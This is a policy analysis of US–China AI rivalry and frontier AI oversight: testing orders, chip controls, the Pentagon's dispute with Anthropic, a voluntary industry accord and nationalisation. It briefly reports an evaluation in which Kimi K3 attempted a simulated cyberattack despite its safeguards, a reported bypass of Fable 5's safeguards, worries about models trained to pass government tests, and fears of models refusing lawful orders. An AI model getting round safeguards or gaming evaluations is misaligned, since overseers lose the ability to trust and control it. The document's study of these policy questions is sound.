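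In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models at one kind of web programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American lead. A week after the model's release, the British and American testing bodies found it far behind at cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to match a closed American model on one index but remained 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another.

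The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The American lead is therefore more durable than Abiri's figures suggest, but China has matched each advance within months.

### A month of testing beside the lead

The table compares the testing periods in the June 2026 order (30 days) and the cancelled draft (90 days) with different estimates of the lead.

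| Estimate | American lead | 30 days as a share of the lead | 90 days as a share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 on its developer's chosen tests | About 2 months | 49% | 148% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index | 93 days | 32% | 97% |
| Smallest gap since 2023 | 4 months | 25% | 74% |
| Average gap since 2023 | 7 months | 14% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 on the US government's tests | About 8 months | 12% | 37% |
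| Largest gap since 2023 | 14 months | 7% | 21% |

A 30-day test is short compared with most of these estimates of the lead, but a 90-day test could use up nearly all of it under the less favourable ones. However, companies can keep working while officials test, so the delays do not accumulate. With a 30-day test, a company's tenth model would come out 30 days late rather than 300.

A later release would also hold back Chinese developers if they train their models partly on the answers of American ones, as American officials allege. The United States would lose more of its lead if tests occupied the company's best engineers, or if officials could keep extending the deadline.

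### China's rules and its catch-up

China is the best case for testing whether regulation slows developers down, because it has competed with the United States under stricter rules. It began regulating AI seriously in 2021. Rules on the algorithms that recommend news and videos took effect in March 2022, rules on deepfakes in January 2023, and the most important rules, on generative AI, in August 2023.

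Under the 2023 rules, companies must register generative models with the government and test them before offering them to the public. According to Sheehan, testers ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly", and companies must screen the training data in a similar way.

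These requirements slowed Chinese companies at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Abiri reports that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, was about six months late. But Baidu had opened it to invited users in March 2023, before officials had published a draft of the rules. Eleven companies reportedly had approval by early September, so much of the delay probably came from waiting for officials to write the rules. Abiri writes that most leading models later passed within weeks.

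Chinese officials registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. In September and October 2026 they registered 133, which brought the total to 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registration has not stopped companies from launching services. The figures leave out refusals, waiting times and companies that never applied, so they do not measure how much registration has held companies back.

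China's best models were far behind when the 2023 rules took effect, yet by early 2025 DeepSeek was competing with the leading American developers. Sheehan does not credit regulation for this, and thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, but American companies have more money and chips, which helped them regain some of their advantage in the year before June 2026.

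Copying may also have helped Chinese laboratories. The Decoder reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Chan told a House committee that distillation could not fully explain China's progress, because Chinese laboratories had also published genuine innovations.

The comparison is also limited because the rules mainly prevent chatbots from giving the public politically forbidden answers, which is a different task from showing that a model cannot help someone build a weapon. A developer can also train and study a model privately before registering it. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, considers China's approach lenient and thinks it may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Zhang and Sheehan can both be partly right, since a government can be strict about political content and relaxed about other harms.

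China's experience is strong evidence against the claim that compulsory testing before release must ruin a country's AI industry. Testing may still have slowed the industry, though, because nobody knows how quickly China would have caught up without it.

### How Beijing's confidence affects its rules

Chinese officials have also worried that rules would slow their country's companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, divides the years since 2017 into four periods and finds that Beijing loosens control when it thinks China is behind and tightens it when it feels strong.

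| Period | How Beijing saw its position | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but able to catch up | Invested heavily and regulated little |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in fields such as facial recognition | Wrote rules on algorithms and deepfakes, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after OpenAI released ChatGPT | Softened the generative AI rules and postponed a general AI law |
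| From early 2025 | Close to the frontier, after DeepSeek's success | Required labels on AI-generated content and restricted some researchers' travel |

The clearest example is China's 2023 regulation of generative AI. The April draft required companies to guarantee that all training data and answers were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected in public and companies lobbied quietly, and the July version was milder. ChatGPT had just shown how far behind China was, but the economy was also weak, and either could have made officials more willing to listen.

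Singer and Sheehan say that confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the first period, officials regulated little even though the economy was growing at about 6.5 per cent a year. This suggests that their view of China's position had an effect separate from that of growth, although few governments had AI rules at the time.

Since the paper appeared in July 2025, China has mostly tightened its control of AI. Officials have enforced the labelling rules more strictly, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The government has revived its plans for a general AI law, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*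 (2026).

This fits the pattern, since Chinese models were close to the American frontier by then. But The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) attributes some of the tightening to concern about American models such as Mythos, so officials may have acted from fear as well as confidence.

Other changes leave developers more freedom. China's new five-year plan mentions AI safety for the first time, but also calls for "trigger-based regulation". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* explains that under this approach, regulators would let companies innovate and step in when a concrete risk appeared. A government that still needs growth has reason to regulate this way, though it may act too late to prevent a sudden accident.

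### What rules have cost other industries

Regulation can be expensive. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. AI companies similarly complain that money spent on compliance is not available for research. They also warn that investors and skilled workers will move to countries with fewer rules.

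Abiri cites cases in which better-organised regulation saved time. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test new products under supervision, and this cut the usual wait for authorisation by 40 per cent. The firms that completed these tests also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator may have chosen firms that were already more promising.

In the United States, the median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and set deadlines for it. This is good evidence that well-funded regulators work faster. But a review of that length would still be longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI.

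Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. IBM reports that adopting cross-industry standards for recording where data comes from more than halved the time it took to clear data for use, but IBM sells tools for managing AI. A survey in which investors asked for clearer rules was about digital assets, not AI.

Abiri relies most on environmental rules. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed standards can lead companies to innovations that repay the cost of compliance, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. A factory that has to cut pollution may find it was wasting fuel. Abiri also credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles with helping to create Tesla.

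The comparison with AI has limits. Engineers can measure exhaust emissions, but there is no agreed measure of whether a frontier model is safe. Savings from cleaner production can also take years to appear, while the lead in AI is a matter of months. And a safety rule may lead to better safety tools without helping anyone build a more capable model. A review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is better evidence that regulation often does little harm to competitiveness than that its benefits make up for its expense.

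### When weak rules make AI less safe

A government worried about losing its lead may regulate the businesses that use AI but not the frontier developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can make AI less safe than having no rule. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI, a specialist adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening, and both can work on its safety.

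Suppose each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Minimum safety level | Added by developer | Added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist's product only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
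| 0.8 for the developer's model and 1.6 for the specialist's product | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When the rule covers only the specialist, the developer can stop working on safety because the specialist must reach 0.9 anyway. The specialist does all the safety work and barely makes a profit, and the product is less safe than before.

Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half of the revenue, so both do too little. Rules that apply to both companies commit them to doing more, and both earn more as a result. In the full version of the model, where the companies also choose how well the AI performs, Laufer and colleagues find that well-placed rules can improve both safety and performance.

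These results depend on customers paying more for a safer product, which they have little reason to do when the safeguards protect other people. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and punish every violation, and it leaves out foreign rivals that could take customers while both companies improve their products. The model gives a government a good reason to include frontier developers in its rules, but it does not show that the rules would preserve a national lead.

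### Whether speed makes a country safer

Defenders of rapid development argue that a much stronger country can deter attacks. Abiri traces this idea to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who wrote that the stronger side need not fight to get what it wants and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. A more concrete argument for speed is that a country that gets the best AI model first can find and repair weaknesses in its own software before an enemy has a model that can exploit them.

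Abiri objects that dangerous capabilities soon spread to other countries and to criminals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives both sides some support. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 still finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and it would not be able to recall copies that people had already made.

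Those who want to go faster can fairly point out that American safety rules would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3, but an American lead would not have stopped it either. A lead gives defenders some months to prepare, which makes the country safer only if they use that time. Speed also protects much less against an accident or a loss of control, because that danger comes from a country's own models and arrives sooner if developers hurry.

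Early testing can help defenders prepare by showing them what a new model can attack before criminals have anything similar. But under the June order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before power companies and banks receive it, which could delay their repairs by a month. Giving them access when the government's tests begin would avoid most of that delay, but more people could then leak or misuse the model.

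## How rivalry gives governments control over AI developers

Officials can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer hands it over, by choice or because the law requires it. Private companies build the best models and employ most of the people who understand them. A government that fears a foreign rival therefore needs these companies but has reason to distrust them. Johansen and Kruck built a theory of military innovation around this problem, which yields a clear prediction about frontier AI.

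### The competence–control trade-off

In this theory, a state controls private experts when it can get the military technology it wants from them and keep that technology from its rivals. Experts may do poor work, for example because a company saves its best engineers for customers who pay more. They may also act against the state's wishes, for example by selling drone software to a hostile country. Close supervision makes both problems less likely, but it also reduces the independence that makes experts good at their work, so a government has to give up some competence or some control.

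Johansen and Kruck describe four ways of handling this:

- In collaboration, the state pools money and staff with companies and expects them to cooperate because the partnership benefits them.
- In soft regulation, companies do the work and follow voluntary guidelines that nobody enforces.
- In state capacity-building, the government develops the technology in its own laboratories so that it can manage without the companies.
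- In hard regulation, companies still do the work, but under binding laws or contracts with monitoring and penalties.

When technology changes quickly, officials tend to favor soft regulation, because they know less than the companies do and intervening more would mostly slow the companies down. Geopolitical competition makes officials less willing to let companies decide what to develop and whom to sell it to, so they tend to build state capacity instead. Which approach they choose depends on how strong each pressure is.

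| | Moderate geopolitical competition | Strong geopolitical competition |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | Collaboration | State capacity-building |
| Strong technological change | Soft regulation | Hard regulation |

Hard regulation is a compromise for governments that badly want both competence and control. It gives them less control than a state laboratory would, but lets them keep more of the companies' skill. Johansen and Kruck do not expect any of the four arrangements to last, because each sacrifices something officials want.

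### American autonomous weapons since the 1990s

Johansen and Kruck tested the theory on American autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. To measure geopolitical competition, they compared American and Chinese military spending and looked at how American officials described China's intentions. To measure technological change, they used the number of AI patents worldwide, the computing power developers used to train models, and reports of breakthroughs.

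| Period | Geopolitical competition | Technological change | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate: the US spent about 13 times as much as China on defence | Moderate: AI research was recovering from years of stagnation | Collaboration |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Moderate: officials saw China mainly as an economic competitor | Strong: yearly AI patents almost tripled between 2000 and 2010 | Soft regulation |
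| Mid to late 2010s | Strong: the spending ratio fell from about 7 in 2010 to 3.7 in 2015 | Moderate: patents levelled off and dipped around 2016 | State capacity-building |
| Early 2020s | Strong: the ratio hardly changed, but officials feared China more | Strong: patents rose by 62.7 per cent from 2021 to 2022 | Hard regulation |

Each approach disappointed officials and led them to try another. An early project to build a weapon that would circle an area and find its own targets failed. In the 2000s the army treated Boeing almost as a partner in a huge programme of networked vehicles, had trouble supervising the company, and eventually cancelled the programme. The navy then planned a combat drone, changed the requirements several times, and ended up with a drone for refuelling other aircraft.

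By the early 2020s the Pentagon was spending more on private contractors and supervising them more closely. It drew up a list of approved drones and required more thorough testing of the drones it used. New laws stopped government agencies from buying Chinese drones, and the US government banned exports of advanced AI chips to China.

### How well the history supports the theory

The measure of technological change is the weakest part of the study. Johansen and Kruck write that the computing power used in training kept growing at its old rate in the late 2010s and was doubling every 3.4 months by the early 2020s. But OpenAI had published the same 3.4-month figure in 2018 for the largest training runs since 2012. By that measure, change was already fast in the third period, and the theory would have predicted hard regulation instead of state capacity-building. In 2016, when patents dipped,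 a program by Google's DeepMind beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years earlier than many experts had expected.

Total military spending is also a poor measure of competition in AI, because it includes pay, fuel and wars. It barely changed between the third and fourth periods, so the main evidence that competition was still intensifying is officials' statements. Officials also use such statements to justify new controls, so the evidence for the cause partly overlaps with the evidence for the effect.

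Some policies do not fit the periods neatly. Johansen and Kruck list the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons under the late 2010s, when, according to the theory, the state built its own capacity. But the directive is a set of rules, and the Pentagon first issued it in 2012, when soft regulation supposedly prevailed.

The larger difficulty is that one country provides only one example of each combination. If researchers read the evidence differently and moved one period to another box in the table, the theory would lose a quarter of its support. Johansen and Kruck accept that a single case limits how far they can generalise, and suggest studying Britain, India, Israel and China.

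The study also counts several rules as hard regulation even though they mainly concern military purchases and exports. None of them required an American developer to prove that a civilian product was safe. So even if the theory is right, it predicts strong security control but not whether the public will get any protection.

### Safety reports under a Korean War law

By 2023, American officials regarded China as a serious rival and AI was advancing quickly, so the theory predicts hard regulation. President Biden's order on AI that October came close. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national defence.

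The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than outsiders estimated for any model then available. Developers also had to report their safety test results, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this established the important principle that the state may look more closely into frontier AI than into ordinary private property.

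The order is the best recent example of the hope that officials will use powers created for a foreign threat to prevent accidents at home. But the powers were modest, since officials could not stop a release even if they read a worrying test result. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024 and had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, fifteen months after his predecessor issued it. Higgs's history of crisis powers suggests that such authority tends to outlive its original purpose, but this authority ended before any agency had built up a large staff or a routine that depended on it.

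### Testing by agreement

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* made the institute the main point of contact for developers who wanted the government to test their models. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements.

Trump kept this arrangement but tied it more closely to rivalry. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", told CAISI to examine frontier models for national security risks and to check Chinese models for the Communist Party's views. CAISI can test a Chinese model without permission if the developer lets people download it, but it needs the company's cooperation to test an unreleased American one.

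OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department published a page celebrating the new agreements and soon took it down, during a dispute within the government about who should handle models such as Mythos. The June 2026 testing order then put the NSA in charge of deciding which models were dangerous enough for it to cover.

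The administration had still not published its testing framework in September, when a group of organisations asked it to do so in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. The letter argues that Congress needs to see how the administration reviews models in order to write good laws on the subject. The government has a reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an enemy could learn from them. It has much less reason to withhold who does the testing and what happens when a model fails.

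### Controls on chips and models

The US government has used much stronger powers to keep AI from China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American chip companies objected that they would lose sales, but officials tightened the rules the next year. The rules fit Johansen and Kruck's prediction well because they bind domestic companies, carry penalties and hurt their business for the sake of competition with China.

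The controls became less consistent under Trump. After banning exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the administration agreed that August to license sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Taking a share of the revenue did not reduce any security risk from the chip, so officials were evidently weighing security against other aims.

Chinese developers had been getting around the chip controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing them. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if the data centre supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects to wait a year or more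 between major models, about twice as long as now, if it loses this access completely. A developer that hopes to have the rule relaxed might exaggerate its effect, but a longer wait is plausible because training depends heavily on chips.

Officials have also used security powers to decide who may use American models. CNBC reported that Anthropic told the European Commission in 2026 that the company needed American permission to share its Mythos model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. People familiar with the talks said the American government generally opposed sharing the model with other governments because it wanted to keep its lead. Europeans who wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their banks and power companies therefore had to wait for American approval.

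Soon afterwards the government restricted access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had prepared for the public. Officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards, and The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud division had alerted them. Anthropic said the problem was too limited to justify a broad restriction. The government published no evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

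The restriction was temporary, but it is the closest American officials have come to refusing a frontier model permission to launch. It may well have protected the public. But officials had no published standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous and no settled procedure for appeals, so an official who wants to punish a company could give the same order, for the same stated reason, as one who is being cautious.

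### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company allowed many military uses of its Claude models but prohibited two: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

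Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court's account of the dispute.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
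| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a significant risk to the military's supply chain |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The Pentagon's case rests partly on who should decide how the government uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's executives. Officials also feared that a model might refuse an order during an operation. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

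Contract terms that let a government use an AI model for any lawful purpose protect people only as well as the law does. American agencies already buy personal data from brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could search it far more thoroughly than their staff can. Congress could settle the dispute over these terms by setting limits itself, which would also answer the objection that a company has no right to set them. Until it does, a supplier's contract may be one of the few restrictions on some uses.

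If Hegseth disliked Anthropic's terms, he could have bought a different model. Declaring the company a risk also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. He made the declaration under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order by Hegseth that would have barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

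On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The judges were deciding whether the Pentagon had enough grounds for this fear, which is easier to show than that Anthropic would do it.

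The appeals court's September decision left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported no reply from the government and no ruling on the request as of the next day.

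The dispute illustrates the trade-off between competence and control. In early June, while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, The Cairo Review noted reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Officials seem to have wanted to punish the company for its independence without losing its best model.

The government's control also worked against caution here. The contract terms and the penalty would count as hard regulation under the theory, but the government used them against two safeguards that Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic kept the safeguards, and the Pentagon excluded Claude. Democratic accountability worked better, as two courts made the government explain its actions and one overruled it, even though the case concerned military technology and the government cited national security.

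### The White House accord

The agreement that Trump and six companies reached in September commits developers to much less. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in the White House's December statement). Microsoft and Amazon, which run much of the computing that AI companies depend on, did not sign.

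Each company's safety team, outside auditor and board committee will oversee controls that cover biology, chemical weapons, hacking and whether models behave as intended. Stan sets out the timetable from the December meeting.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
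| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. They will write those standards themselves, so an audit could show that a company met its own minimum without showing that the minimum was high enough. The auditors have no deadline. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds that companies do not have to publish the results, so a company could receive a bad report without its customers or Congress finding out.

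The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. When asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the government would catch those responsible and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public. If a company announced an audit that never happened, the commission might have a case, so the accord could have some legal effect. But a company could avoid this risk by keeping its public statements vague.

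The accord's supporters see it as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg said that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and the text says that turning the promises into law over time may make sense. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Moving from promises to law has a precedent. The *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that the Biden administration was preparing an executive order, and three months later Biden signed the order that contained the reporting duty. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so a similar move from promises to law is less likely soon.

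Gan's model implies that the accord leaves each company with as much reason to hurry as before.

Lawsuits may put more pressure on companies than the accord does. A 2026 class action against OpenAI concerns a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its AI acted on its own. Duball also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the hack, and that executives had asked for faster testing. If the plaintiffs win, every developer will have a financial reason to take such warnings seriously, whether or not it signed the accord.

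### Whether rivalry produced hard regulation

The table sorts the federal measures by the kind of oversight they mainly provide and by whom they bind.

| Measure | Main kind of oversight | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Company promises of 2023 | Public safety | Neither companies nor the government |
| Defense Production Act reports, 2023–25 | Public safety | Companies, until January 2025 |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Public safety and security | Neither |
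| Chip export controls, including the 2026 rule on remote access | Security | Companies |
| National security memoranda of 2024 and June 2026 | Security | The government |
| June 2026 testing order | Security, with some public safety | The government, since companies may refuse |
| Restriction on Fable 5 | Security and public safety | One company |
| "Any lawful use" terms and Anthropic's exclusion | Security | Companies that work for the Pentagon |
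| Court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion | Democratic accountability | The government |
| White House accord | Public safety | Neither |

Johansen and Kruck's prediction holds for security control, where officials have tightened their rules on chips and punished a company that refused their terms. It fails for public safety, where the only lasting federal duty on developers ended in January 2025 and voluntary promises replaced it. California and New York laws do require developers to report, but those states are not in a rivalry with China.

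The theory's defenders could reply that it concerns military technology, not civilian safety rules. That is fair, but it means strong competition with a rival gives little reason to expect safety regulation.

The events of 2025 also suggest that party politics may help explain changes in AI policy. Federal safety reporting ended on the day a Republican president took office, as his party had promised, although neither China's strength nor the speed of AI progress changed that day. Johansen and Kruck reject this explanation for the changes in military AI policy, because soft regulation continued from a Republican president to a Democratic one, and state capacity-building began under a Democrat and peaked under a Republican.

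Party politics explains less of what happened next, since the same president was in office. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution in two directives that Trump issued in June 2026, the testing order and a national security memorandum. By then the government had seen what Mythos could do, and this new capability, which threatened American banks, seems to have influenced him more than years of general concern about accidents.

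### Nationalising AI laboratories

Some writers expect the government to go beyond regulation and take over the leading AI laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies. He predicted that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill on superintelligence mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

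Nationalisation usually means that the state becomes the owner. The Cairo Review argues that it matters more who holds the model, who may use it and who decides when to release it, since a government can take over those decisions and leave the shares in private hands. It expects American control to grow in stages:

- The government first learns what companies are doing, through reports and tests.
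- It then gains a say over some training, releases and users.
- Next, laboratories do secret work for the armed forces and come to depend on the government for business, chips and electricity.
- The state takes ownership only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

According to the article, four events could give governments control sooner. A developer might build a model that it admits is too dangerous to release, as has arguably already happened with Mythos. Officials might learn of a major advance too late. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models, or China might make a breakthrough.

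The case for a government takeover is strongest if AI becomes as dangerous as some of its developers expect. Few people would let a company own nuclear weapons and decide who could use them. A single national project could also end the race among American companies, keep its models in better-guarded buildings, and answer to officials voters can remove.

The main practical objection to a government takeover is that it might damage the AI laboratories. They depend on researchers who can easily find other jobs, and many might leave if they had to work under military secrecy. A takeover would also raise difficult questions about compensation, patents and the constitution. Foreign customers who feared that Washington could cut them off might turn to Chinese models they can download and keep.

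China's government could take over a laboratory more easily because it faces fewer legal limits, but it too could make the laboratory less competent by doing so. Beijing wants its companies to attract talented engineers and sell to commercial customers, and an ordinary state enterprise might do both badly. The Cairo Review describes China's approach as "state steering", in which officials influence private companies through registration rules, public contracts and access to computing power.

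American experience with nuclear power gives other reasons for doubt. Even when the government had a nuclear monopoly, it depended on contractors, and the Atomic Energy Commission hid concerns about the safety of reactors it was promoting. A national AI laboratory would have the same conflict of interest unless Congress gave a separate agency the power to inspect it and stop its work. A single project might also make the race with China worse, since Beijing would have more reason to treat American AI as a weapon.

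For these reasons, The Cairo Review argues that formal nationalisation is not close, but that "soft nationalization is already underway". The second claim uses the word too loosely. Aircraft makers also report defects and submit to government tests, but people don't call them nationalised. It would be a different kind of control for officials to decide case by case who may use an AI product, as they did with Mythos and Fable 5, or to make companies so dependent on military contracts that they could not refuse a demand.

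Trump has also shown interest in having the government take shares in the leading AI laboratories, as his administration did with the chipmaker Intel. Shares might give the public part of the profits and give officials a voice on company boards. But the shares could lose value whenever a regulator delayed a new model, so the government would have a financial reason to allow the release, in addition to competition with a foreign rival.
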